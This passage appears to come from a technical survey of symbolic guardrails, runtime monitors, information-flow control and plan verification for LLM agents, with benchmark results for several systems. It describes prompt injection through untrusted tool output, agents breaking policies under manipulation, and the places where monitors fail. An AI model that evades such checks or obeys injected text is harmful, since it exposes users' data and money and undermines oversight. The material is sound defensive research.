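The medical policy also has a large effect on the result. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 of its requirements, and another 38 came from an automated hazard analysis, which works backwards from possible harms to rules that would prevent them. No clinician reviewed either set. Without this policy, the enforceable share rises to 59 of 69 (86%), and none of those 59 requirements needs an order or data-flow rule. Real medical policies may be easier or harder to encode than this one.

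The researchers also did the classifying themselves. They discussed borderline cases together, and one of them built and tested a check for nearly every requirement they called enforceable, so they are less likely to have overstated what can be enforced. They consider 74% a lower bound because other techniques might cover more. That is reasonable, but a check may capture only part of what a sentence means, which would make the figure too high. The count also gives a sentence about tone the same weight as one about refunds.

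The results for coding agents are less encouraging. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for these agents. Of the 1,361 rules, 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style, close to the 18% of airline requirements that Hong and colleagues found unenforceable. But 16% depended on the order of events or the flow of data, such as a rule to run the tests before saving changes to the project's history.

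Many of the rules also left out details that a program would need. Zheng and colleagues classed 1,127 of the rules as observable by the system, but only 26.4% of those specified every command and file involved. "Never push to main directly" is complete, but "Run the full test suite before committing" omits the command that runs the tests in that project. A language model did most of the labelling, and people checked a sample of 100 statements. The airline policy has less of this problem because its agent works through a few named tools.

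### Rules that a program can't decide

Hong and colleagues found four recurring kinds of requirement among the 33 that they judged unenforceable.

Some safety rules are about style. A medical assistant may have to stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgement, but a program can't reliably measure neutrality. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends hard checks for rules that are defined well enough. For a fuzzy aim such as avoiding sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them), it recommends methods that work only some of the time. A company can also replace the most sensitive messages with fixed text, though this will sound stiff.

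Rules against fabrication are difficult for a different reason. The airline's agent may give only information that came from the customer or the tools. To enforce this, a program would have to identify the claims in each sentence and check whether the trace supports them. A program can check some details. Bouchekir and colleagues' program blocks any call with an identifier, such as a location code, that no earlier tool result contained. It also rejects a reply if the agent claims the windows are closed without having made a call to close them. But it can't catch a made-up explanation of why a charging station is shut.

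Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, did best on tasks that test whether it admits what it can't do, getting 70% of them right on all three attempts. It did worst, at 40%, on ambiguous requests. This fits their view that looking up facts is easier to automate than deciding when to ask. However, each type had only ten tasks, and the ambiguous ones may be harder.

The agent may also have to follow a procedure. When booking a flight, the airline's agent should get the customer's details before the details of the trip. A program can enforce the order of tool calls, but this order is probably harder to enforce because the steps take place in conversation, where a customer may give both sets of details in one message or correct a name halfway through. Hong and colleagues suggest splitting the work between two agents, with the second starting only after the first has finished. That would enforce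 the order, but it requires a redesign, and customers who had already given everything in one message might have to repeat themselves.

The remaining kind of rule needs common sense. For example, under the airline's policy, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. People will usually agree on what counts as asking, but no field in the database records whether the customer has asked.

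### Narrowing a vague rule

Hong and colleagues use the compensation rule to show how a vague rule can become checkable. An early version of their study, *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*, suggested blocking the compensation tools until the customer mentions the word "compensation". The current version is stricter and requires the customer's reply to match the word exactly. Here is how the two would treat some possible messages:

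| Customer's message | Is the customer asking? | Mention required | Exact match required |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Compensation" | yes | allow | allow |
| "I want compensation for the delay." | yes | allow | block |
| "You owe me for the hotel." | yes | block | block |
| "I don't want compensation, just get me home." | no | allow | block |

Both versions sometimes give the wrong result. Requiring the customer to mention the word lets through someone who has declined compensation and blocks someone who asks for it in other words. An exact match is very hard to trigger by accident, but hardly anyone would send only that word unprompted. The agent would have to tell customers to type it, which is close to making the offer that the original rule prohibits.

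Narrowing the rule also changed what it covers. The original restricts what the agent may offer, while both replacements restrict only which tools it may use. An agent could still use its reply to promise a voucher it can't issue. Such promises can be expensive. In 2024, Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled, according to a news report cited by Hong and colleagues.

Hong and colleagues regard the choice as an engineering trade-off between the burden of enforcement and the remaining risk. A strict version makes sense if a wrong payment is expensive and a blocked customer can easily reach a human. A looser version is fairer if blocked customers would lose money they were owed.

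*Sapien* (2026) describes a way to keep the rule's original meaning. In its policy language, most of a rule is formal, but an author can write one condition in plain English for a language model to judge. The airline could block the compensation tools until the model decides that the customer has asked for compensation. This handles "you owe me for the hotel" much better than a word match, but it brings back the weaknesses of a model-based check.

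### What the checks changed in practice

In the last part of their study, Hong and colleagues ran agents on the three benchmarks with and without symbolic checks. The agents had the full policy in their prompts either way. In the runs without checks, the same program recorded violations but did not stop them.

| Agent and tasks | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
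|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 50 airline tasks | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5, 50 airline tasks | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-5, 100 in-car tasks | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-5, 300 medical tasks | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| GPT-5, 50 hostile medical tasks | 62% | not measured | not measured |

In the hostile tasks, a simulated user tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule. The stronger model broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks, but it still broke a rule in a fifth of them. Both models are now well behind the best available.

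These rates may be somewhat high because some checks needed an argument that the original tool didn't have, such as the customer's ID. Hong and colleagues paused the run and asked the model to repeat its call with the extra argument, then resumed with the original call. If the model couldn't supply the argument, they counted a violation, even though the action itself might have been allowed. In 10% of the GPT-5 airline tasks, they couldn't get the model to repeat the call and recorded the result as unknown.

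With the checks on, violations fell to zero in every test. This was guaranteed, because the program blocks exactly the calls it would otherwise count as violations. False blocks from a badly encoded rule, like the baggage gate that Reddy and colleagues tested, would also count as prevented violations. CAR-bench's own policy score rose from 0.83 to 0.97. This is better evidence because the score doesn't come from the same checks, though it relies partly on a language model as judge.

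Success rose in every comparison, but the airline gains could be due to chance. The in-car gain is statistically significant, and so is the medical gain in the table, where the agent had eight named tools. When the agent wrote its own web requests to the records system, it succeeded on 64% of tasks without checks, and the difference from 67% could be due to chance. From reading the traces, Hong and colleagues think rejections help because the agent learns what went wrong and can try again, but they did not test this separately.

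Matveev's results suggest that rules in code may help most with consistency. On 30 hidden CAR-bench tasks, the assistant completed 60% on all three attempts, compared with 13.3% for the organisers' baseline on the same model. The runner-up had the same number of successful attempts overall but completed only 50% of tasks on all three. It solved more tasks at least once, 76.7% compared with 66.7% for Matveev's assistant. Matveev suggests that enforcing one path also prevents some lucky recoveries. The assistant differed from the others in more than its rules, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in results came from the rules.

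The zero for the medical tasks covers only 24 of the 34 enforceable requirements. Hong and colleagues added checks for 23, and the benchmark already enforced one. The other ten needed medical knowledge that the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug, so an agent could have prescribed a drug in the wrong unit without the program recording a violation.

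## Rules about order and data flow, and what a monitor can enforce

Nearly all the enforceable requirements that Hong and colleagues counted need only simple checks. Rules about the order of events or the flow of data are harder to enforce, because a program has to keep a record of earlier steps. Some rules can't be enforced even with a complete record, and computer scientists worked out which ones long before language-model agents existed.

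### A rule that needs memory

The retail policy in τ-bench tells the agent to identify the customer, by email or by name and postcode, before it does anything else. A call to fetch order #W8855135 may therefore be fine at one moment and forbidden at another, although the call looks the same both times. A state machine can tell the two apart. It is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them when certain events occur. This rule needs two states:

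| State | Proposed call | Verdict | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not identified | Customer lookup | allow | Identified if the lookup finds the customer, otherwise unchanged |
| Not identified | Any other tool | block | Not identified |
| Identified | Any tool | allow | Identified |

The machine waits for the lookup's result before it changes state, because a failed lookup identifies nobody. Here it is on two sessions about the same order:

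| Session | Proposed call | State before the call | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming | Look up the customer by email (succeeds) | Not identified | allow |
| Conforming | Fetch the order | Identified | allow |
| Conforming | Return the camera | Identified | allow |
| Violating | Fetch the order | Not identified | block |

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that produced the violating session. A simulated customer, Sofia Li, asked to return a digital camera, and the agent immediately fetched her order and told her what was in it. DynaGuard, a language model that judges an agent's actions against a written policy, was monitoring the agent and let the call through.

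Two states are too few for a real shop, because once the agent has identified Sofia, this machine would let her ask about anybody's order. An engineer would also store the customer's ID in a variable and compare it with the owner of each order.

Cedar can't do this remembering. It decides each request from the request itself and the data that arrives with it, and it keeps no record of earlier requests. The enforcement point has to keep the history and pass on the relevant part, for instance in a field called `verifiedUser`:

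```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"GetOrderDetails", resource)
unless {
  context has verifiedUser && resource has owner &&
  resource.owner == context.verifiedUser
};
```

The harness, never the model, must fill in that field after a successful lookup. Cedar then makes the comparison every time. But part of the rule is now in the harness code that sets the field, which tests of the Cedar rules don't cover. If a developer forgets to clear the field when a new customer takes over the conversation, the new customer can read the previous customer's orders, and reviewing the Cedar rules won't reveal the mistake.

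### Order rules in Agent-C

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built, keeps the whole rule in one language and evaluates it on the trace. `Before` means that whenever the agent calls one tool, it must already have called another. `After` means that a call to one tool must eventually be followed by a call to another. `Seq` requires both calls to occur, in the given order. A rule can attach conditions to the arguments, and `Before` can also refer to the earlier call's result and to the current database. Lightly simplified, the identification rule looks like this:

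```
before(
  get_order_details(order_id = o), True,
  f: find_user_id_by_email(email = any),
  output(f) != "Error: user not found" &&
  state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(f) &&
  state(exists_order(o)) == true
)
```

Before the agent fetches order `o`, it must have successfully looked up a customer by email. The order must exist and belong to that customer. This version covers only email, so the shop would need to add an "or" condition for customers who give their name and postcode instead.

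A rule about order can easily leave out conditions on an earlier step's result. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for a security team's agent described as "Human approval before strong action". The formula checks only that the agent requested approval before it cut a computer off from the network, so a request that the human turned down would also satisfy it.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas. It then uses Z3, a solver that determines whether any values could make a set of formulas true, to check whether the trace can still continue in a way that satisfies every rule. If it can, the call runs. If Z3 finds that it can't, or gives no answer within two minutes, Agent-C discards the call.

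With an open model, Agent-C can step back to the start of the rejected call and have the model generate a different one. Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose enough of the generation process for this, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. When the small Qwen3-8B was tested on retail tasks, stepping back reduced the tokens (word fragments) it produced per step from 600 to 359 and raised the share of tasks it completed from 36.5% to 42.1%.

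Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. Their measure of success counts a task only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule:

| Model and tasks | Runs without a violation, no checks | Success without checks | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
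| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

With Agent-C, no run broke a rule. The design ensures this as long as the rules used for scoring match the rules used for checking. The gains in success are harder to interpret because an unguarded agent that finishes the job but breaks a rule scores nothing. Some of the gain may therefore come from fewer broken rules rather than more finished jobs. The airline figures deserve less weight than the retail ones because they come from the original tasks, about half of which have known problems.

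With rules for the same policies, AgentSpec left violations in 16% of Qwen3-32B's retail runs and 21% of its airline runs. It completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C, 38.7% compared with 35.8%. Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for both systems, and AgentSpec's own developers might have written rules that covered more of the policies.

The evaluation also included 17 hostile tasks for each domain, in which the simulated customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to a different payment account. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the retail policy in only four of the 17 retail tasks and took the harmful action in five. With Agent-C, it never took the harmful action. This again follows from the design, because a run counted as harmful only if it broke the policy.

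The price was time. An ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with neither.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

Suppose an airline's AI agent must not pass medical details to hotels. A program that searches each outgoing email for words from the passenger's medical note could miss a paraphrase. Information-flow control, a method much older than language models, labels every piece of data and works out the label of anything made from that data, regardless of wording.

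*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a secrecy label, which lists who may read the data, and a trust label, which lists who may have written it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both can read the result, and anyone who may have written either counts as a possible writer.

Say the agent reads a passenger's medical note and a hotel's room offer, then drafts an email to the hotel:

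| Data | Who may read it | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical note | passenger, airline | passenger, airline |
| Room offer | passenger, airline, hotel | hotel |
| Draft email based on both | passenger, airline | passenger, airline, hotel |

The secrecy rule requires every recipient of a message to be a permitted reader of it. The hotel isn't one, so the enforcement point blocks the email. It would let the agent send the same text to the passenger.

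The verdict would be the same if the draft said only "We confirm the room for Friday". Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so the program assumes that all of them did. One private record near the start of a conversation can therefore restrict everything the agent writes afterwards.

Trust labels protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. The hotel's offer might include an instruction to forward the passenger's booking to a stranger. Under a strict trust rule, the agent can't take any consequential action once it has read the offer, because the hotel may have influenced the decision. The rule stops the attack without detecting it, but it also stops the agent from booking the room.

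### FIDES and CaMeL

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, reduces this problem by keeping untrusted data away from the model that chooses the actions. If a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If a user asks the model to send three emails to a colleague, it can pass the name to the messaging tool without reading the emails. If the user wants them summarised first, the model can hand the variable to a second model that has no tools, and FIDES stores the summary in another variable.

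In some tasks, the first model must learn something, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, before it can choose the next step. For these, FIDES can limit the second model to answering yes or no. A policy can then permit the next action, since an attacker can't fit instructions into a single yes or no. An attacker could still make the second model give the wrong answer and cause a pointless meeting. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their experiments because few of the tasks needed it.

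CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system also from 2025, goes further. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, one model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in restricted Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and records the sources and permitted readers of every value. Before each call, a policy function checks those records. One function allows a password change only if the new password comes from a trusted source. The records are necessary because an injected instruction can't add a step to the plan but can still corrupt a value.

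Costa and colleagues measured FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and workplace chat tasks. They ran every task both with and without planted attacks. These are the results without attacks, using GPT-4o:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
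| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The paper emphasises that FIDES beats an ordinary agent under the same policies by 8 points. A company with no protection today would compare it with the top row and see a loss of 34 points. About 24 of those points were lost before any policy blocked anything, largely because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. A better model recovers some of them. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks under the policies, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

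A better model won't recover tasks that the policies block on purpose. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment, which a trust rule is meant to prevent. Yu and colleagues had the same problem when their agents had to act on recipients they had found by reading.

In return, the policies stopped the attacks. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policies, and none against FIDES with them. AgentDojo's own scoring counts three against FIDES with policies. The researchers discounted such cases after inspecting them by hand, either because the policy allowed the action or because the attack changed only the wording of a text. These policies still let an attacker make the agent's summary misleading, which may do damage.

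More recently, Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and without attacks. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. They didn't run the same model without protection, so the result doesn't show how much of the shortfall CaMeL caused. In 22 tasks, the model's plan failed to do what the user had asked.

Newer systems combine data flow with order. CaMeLoT adds order rules to CaMeL. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write rules that use both at once, such as this one for refunds:

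```
for every call c to refund a reservation
there is a call d that looked up the same reservation, and
the amount in c derives from the result of d
```

An agent that looks up the reservation and then makes up an amount obeys the order but breaks this rule.

### Information that leaks through decisions

Labels track data as the agent copies and rewrites it, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent checks a passenger's medical note and sends the hotel a standard message, "Please prepare the usual room", only if the note is empty. The message contains nothing private, so its label correctly lets anyone read it, including the hotel. But if the hotel knows this procedure and receives no message, it can infer that the passenger has a medical note.

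This is an implicit flow. It is hard to control because the leak may be a call the agent didn't make, which leaves the enforcement point nothing to inspect. Each decision reveals little, but someone who can trigger many could piece together a private record.

FIDES aims for explicit secrecy, a weaker guarantee than non-interference. Explicit secrecy requires that, for a fixed sequence of calls, changing only the secret data doesn't change what outsiders can see. It doesn't cover what outsiders learn from the choice of sequence or from its timing. Non-interference covers the choice as well, but Costa and colleagues rejected it because, in practice, the agent could make no publicly visible call after reading anything secret. For example, an airline agent that had opened a passenger's record could no longer write to any hotel.

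In ordinary software, an analyst can examine both branches of an "if" statement and see what each would reveal. A language model's decisions have no branches to examine, whereas CaMeL's plans do because they are programs. Even so, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's features prevent strong guarantees. For example, an error can redirect the program, so if a private value causes the error, the steps that follow may reveal something about that value.

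### Safety and liveness

The rules so far forbid something. A company may also want its agent to do something eventually, such as close every support ticket that it opens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the standard definitions of the two kinds. A safety property says that something bad never happens, and a liveness property says that something good eventually does. More exactly, for a property P of a program's runs:

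```
safety:    if a run breaks P, it has some finite beginning
           that no continuation can repair

liveness:  every finite beginning has some continuation
           that satisfies P
```

The rule against fetching an order for an unidentified customer is a safety property, because no later step can undo a violation. The duty to close an open ticket is a liveness property, because the agent can always close the ticket later.

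Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. If "until" has its usual meaning in formal logic, "No other tool until the customer is identified" requires that no other tool runs first (safety) and that the agent eventually identifies the customer (liveness). If a customer says hello and leaves, the conversation violates only the liveness part. The shop presumably never wanted that part, but someone who encodes the rule with a standard "until" operator may include it by accident.

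### Monitors that can only stop a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can intervene only by stopping the program. His argument is based on the information available to such a monitor.

The monitor sees only the current run, so whether a run is allowed can't depend on other runs. It can't observe later steps, and the program might end at any moment. If the run so far would be unacceptable as a complete run, the monitor must stop it, even if the next step would have made the run acceptable. If the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can exactly enforce only safety properties.

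The duty to close tickets is violated if a run ends right after the agent opens one. A monitor that can only stop the agent would therefore have to prevent it from ever opening a ticket. This satisfies the rule but is useless, because it also blocks runs in which the agent would have closed the ticket. Schneider makes the general point that a monitor can always enforce a stricter policy than the intended one, but will then reject some acceptable runs too.

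A deadline turns the duty into a safety property, because a rule like "Close every ticket within an hour" is broken at an identifiable moment. But a monitor can't stop time from passing, and shutting the agent down at the deadline leaves the ticket open. Schneider notes that such monitors can't enforce some safety properties either. For a company, the deadline is still useful because the monitor can use it to time an alert to a person.

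One of his results is that several monitors running together enforce all of their policies at once. A company can therefore write each rule about order separately and add new ones later without any rule weakening another, although together the rules may block too much.

One run isn't enough to show whether an information-flow policy was violated. Whether the hotel learned anything from the missing message depends on what the agent would have done in a different run, where the note was empty. Clarkson and Schneider later used the name hyperproperties for policies like this, which apply to a whole set of runs. Testers can look for leaks by running the agent on records that differ only in the medical note and comparing what the hotel sees. They would need many runs of each record, because a language model's choices vary even on identical inputs. A monitor watching one live session can't make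 this comparison, so it must either enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking all messages after the agent reads a secret, or accept a weaker guarantee, as FIDES does.

### Monitors that can insert and hold back actions

An agent's harness can do more than stop the agent. *More Enforceable Security Policies*, by Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, studies monitors that can suppress an action while the program continues, or insert actions of their own. These monitors can enforce everything that Schneider's can and more, including some properties that aren't safety properties.

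A rule might require every cancellation to come with a refund. The monitor can hold the cancellation until the model also proposes the refund, then run both. If the customer leaves before then, neither action has run and the rule holds. The rule can still be broken if the refund tool itself fails.

Holding actions back works less well for agents than for the abstract programs in the theory, because an agent reads the result of each call before it chooses the next. If the refund tool needs a reference number that the cancellation returns, the model can't propose the refund while the monitor is holding the cancellation. Holding back suits actions whose results later calls don't depend on, such as outgoing emails. For cancellations, a single tool that cancels and refunds together would be simpler.

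A monitor can insert an action when that action is a safe default and the monitor knows its arguments. For example, if a session ends with a ticket open, the harness can escalate the ticket to a human team because the trace contains the ticket number. The harness couldn't resolve the ticket this way, because someone has to decide what the resolution is.

### What this means for an agent

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for their security agent, which investigates alerts and can isolate a computer, meaning cut it off from the network. The theory shows which of them a monitor can enforce by blocking calls:

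| Rule | What the monitor has to know | Is blocking enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Never block an internet address taken from untrusted text | The argument's label | yes |
| Confirm which computer is affected before isolating it | Earlier calls | yes |
| Request approval before any drastic action | Earlier calls | yes |
| Open a ticket before any drastic action | Earlier calls | yes |
| Don't isolate a computer straight after scanning attachments | The previous call | yes |
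| Resolve or escalate every ticket | Later calls | no |
| Isolate the computer at some point | Later calls | no |

They wrote an unsafe plan for each of the seven rules and tested a simplified version of CaMeL on them. It caught only the plan with the untrusted address, because its policies check one call at a time. They expected this, having chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. A monitor that kept a record of earlier calls could have caught four more. Catching the last two would require information about what the agent will do later, which is why CaMeLoT checks the plan instead.

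Agent-C's `After` rules can impose such a duty at runtime, for example by requiring the agent to close every ticket. They never block the agent from opening a ticket, because it could always close the ticket later. The solver can't predict whether the model will propose the closing call or whether the tool will work. If the model ends the session with the ticket still open, Agent-C marks the session as ended in error. A harness could also send the model back to finish the work, but the model might fail again, so after a few attempts the harness would have to insert a default action or call a person.

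A monitor can't predict the model's next call, so it can also approve a series of harmless steps that lead to a dead end. He and colleagues point out that blocking an unsafe action can leave the agent stuck, especially when it can't undo what it has already done. Suppose a customer wants a different flight. The agent cancels the old booking, which the rules allow, and then proposes a new one with a payment method the rules forbid. The monitor correctly blocks the new booking, which leaves the customer without a flight.

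A rule author can sometimes prevent this by replacing a requirement about the future with a condition on the past. The monitor can't check that a new booking will succeed after the cancellation, but it can block the cancellation of the old flight until the new booking exists. The customer may then have to pay for two seats until the refund arrives.

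## How a whole plan is verified before the first step

A monitor that checks one call at a time can't detect that cancelling a customer's old flight may leave them without a new one. If the agent's whole plan is written down first, a program can find a point where the workflow would get stuck, or a required step that is missing, before the agent cancels the old flight.

In some workflows, a developer defines the steps and the routes between them in advance, and a language model only does the work inside each step. In the airline's agent, the model chooses each call after reading the result of the last one, so a program can check the agent's future steps only if the model first writes a plan.

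### Workflows with fixed steps

Developers often build workflows with toolkits such as LangGraph and CrewAI, which store the steps and the routes between them as a graph. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts that graph from the developer's code and tests every route through it without running the agent.

In the Agentproof example, an assistant sorts incoming emails into urgent and normal, drafts replies and sends them. A developer adds a drafting step for normal emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so every normal email stops there without an error. Checking individual calls can't catch this, because the assistant never makes the sending call. Agentproof reports the step with no exit and prints the route that leads to it.

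The software can also check workflows for human approval steps. The basic check passes any workflow that contains one, even if another route reaches the payment tool without approval. A stricter, optional check removes all the approval steps from the graph and searches for any remaining route to a sensitive tool, since that route would bypass approval.

To check rules about order, Agentproof combines the workflow graph with a state machine like the one for identifying retail customers. It explores every reachable pair of workflow step and machine state and reports any that break the rule. The search ignores the conditions on each route, so it can flag a route that no real case would follow. It can also miss violations of some rules. Agentproof's version of "eventually" requires the second event only before the first one happens again, so its rule that approval must follow a deployment would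 accept a workflow that deploys once and never gets approval.

Xavier and colleagues tested the software on 18 workflows that they had written themselves, some with deliberate faults. It found structural faults in five and no approval step in ten, although some of those ten did low-risk jobs that arguably needed none. These results show that the checks can find such faults, but not how common they are in practice. The structural checks were fast, taking about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps. Recognising which steps involve a person is harder. In LangGraph workflows, the software looks for "human" in the step's name, so it would miss the person in a step called `manager_review`.

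None of this helps much with the airline's agent, because its graph would have only two parts, the model and its tools, with arrows in both directions. Every order of calls, including the forbidden ones, is a route through that graph.

### Plans that a model writes

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4 write plans for everyday problems and checks them with a model checker, a program that examines every state a plan can reach. In one problem, a version of the river-crossing puzzle, a counsellor has to escort three family members to another room, one at a time, without leaving either of two quarrelling pairs alone together. A language model extracts the rules from the user's request and translates them into a formal notation, and the user confirms them in plain English. The checker reports any broken rules to the planner, which gets three attempts in total.

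Users can also make a rule less strict, which lowers the chance that VeriPlan checks it. That may be acceptable for a preference, such as when to cook dinner, but not for a safety rule. In a study with 12 people, VeriPlan improved participants' ratings of the plans and of their own experience, but those ratings don't measure how many plans were correct.

VeriPlan's plans are simple lists of steps. He and colleagues point out that these plans have no branches and that nothing checks the steps as they run. A plan for the airline needs branches because the right action depends on what the booking record contains. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, covers VeriPlan among several approaches, including theorem proving and review by a second language model.

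Oracle also puts a check between planning and execution in a design it describes for business customers. In its example, an assistant proposes deleting idle servers. A policy component turns each deletion into structured facts, such as whether the server is in production and whether someone has approved the change, then returns ALLOW or DENY with the rule that applied. This is a vendor's account of a conceptual design. It includes no test results and expressly does not claim to prove the whole system correct. The component could stop the deletion of a production server, but because it judges each operation separately, it might allow two individually harmless deletions that together remove both copies of a database.

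### Tool contracts

To check calls before they run, a verifier needs a description of what each tool does. A tool contract provides this through a precondition, which must be true before the call, and a postcondition, which is true afterwards. A payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and return a confirmation number.

*ToolGate* (2026) checks contracts at runtime. A call runs only if its precondition holds, and the result enters the system's record of the current state only if it satisfies the postcondition, for instance by having the right format. A plan verifier instead assumes that each postcondition will hold and determines what the agent could safely do next.

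A weak contract can let a bad plan pass verification. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer (2025) imagines a user who asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The model writes a shorter plan that deletes every text file. If the goal requires only that those two files be gone, the plan is formally correct. Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, which requires everything else to stay the same. He adds it to the deletion tool's contract, but the plan's goal needs one too. Otherwise the verifier can prove that the tool leaves other kinds of file alone and still accept a plan that deletes every text file.

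Meijer argues for verifying the complete workflow before running any of it. As in CaMeL, this also stops a malicious email from adding a step. He reports no experiments and accepts that some checks still have to happen at runtime.

### A faulty plan in Soteria

Soteria, which He and colleagues built at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, combines contracts, branching plans and a runtime monitor. A language model writes a plan in a small purpose-built language. The plan consists of states (stages of a procedure) and transitions between them. Each transition can call one tool and may have a guard, a condition that must be true before the plan can take that transition.

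Their main example is a plan for cancelling a reservation under two rules. The agent must first check that the customer hasn't flown any segment, and the booking must be at most 24 hours old. Here is the plan in simplified notation:

```
LOOKUP:       booking = get_reservation(id)        -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hours = age_in_hours(booking)        -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hours <= 24                       -> DO_CANCEL
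              otherwise                            -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel_reservation(id)               -> DONE

DONE and NOT_PERMITTED are final states.
```

The plan would treat most customers correctly. But it doesn't check whether a customer has already flown a segment, so it would also cancel the trip of someone who booked in the morning and flew the first segment at noon.

Before running anything, the verifier works through every branch and carries along a symbolic state, which is a description of everything that must be true at that point, whatever the actual values turn out to be. Each tool's postcondition adds a fact, and so does each guard. The verifier also keeps a log of the calls the plan would have made:

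| State | New fact on arrival | Calls logged so far |
|---|---|---|
| `LOOKUP` | `id` is a valid reservation number | none |
| `CHECK_AGE` | `booking` is the record for `id` | lookup |
| `CHECK_RULES` | `hours` is the age of the booking | lookup, age |
| `DO_CANCEL` | `hours` is at most 24 | lookup, age |
| `NOT_PERMITTED` | `hours` is more than 24 | lookup, age |
| `DONE` | the airline's record shows a cancellation | lookup, age, cancel |

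If two branches lead to the same state, the verifier joins their descriptions with "or", since either could be true.

### The three proofs

Soteria turns the plan into a set of logical statements and passes them to Dafny, an automatic program verifier, which tries to prove them:

```
preconditions:  what is known at a state, plus the guard,
                implies the precondition of the tool it calls

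progress:       every state is reachable in some circumstances, and
                what is known there implies that some guard is true

rules:          at every final state, the logged calls obey every rule
```

The example passes the progress check because every booking is either at most 24 hours old or older. If the guards had been "less than 24" and "more than 24", neither would have matched a booking exactly 24 hours old, and Dafny would have reported the gap.

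The plan fails on the rules. In the same simplified notation, the rule about flown segments is:

```
for every cancellation c in the log
there is a flown-segment check d in the log, where
  d came before c,
  d was for the same reservation, and
  d found no flown segments
```

At `NOT_PERMITTED`, the log contains no cancellation, so the plan obeys the rule there. At `DONE`, it contains one cancellation but no check for flown segments. Dafny can't prove the statement, so Soteria rejects the plan and reports the failed rule to the planner. The planner then has to add a state that calls the check. It must also branch on the result, because the rule requires the check to find no flown segments, not just to run.

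This method can also check rules that require a later step. Soteria doesn't allow loops in a plan, so every path through it ends, and "eventually" means "before the end of this path". One rule in the experiments requires an agent that writes a file to read it back. A monitor can't enforce this by blocking the write, but the verifier can reject a plan in which some successful path never reads the file back.

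The three proofs don't rule out every bad ending. For the customer who wants a different flight, a plan could cancel the old booking, then check whether the payment method is allowed, and stop if it isn't. The plan defines what happens after every guard and breaks no payment rule, but it leaves the customer without a flight. To rule this out, someone must also write a postcondition for the whole plan, for example that the customer ends up with either the new flight or the old one. The contract for the cancellation plan has such a postcondition, which guarantees that the reservation is either cancelled or unchanged.

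### Reusing verified parts

Long plans are hard for a model to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding. The planner can call a sub-plan as if it were a tool, and the verifier uses the sub-plan's contract without checking its steps again. In tests with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, sub-plans cut the median plan length from 11 states to 8. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within nine attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

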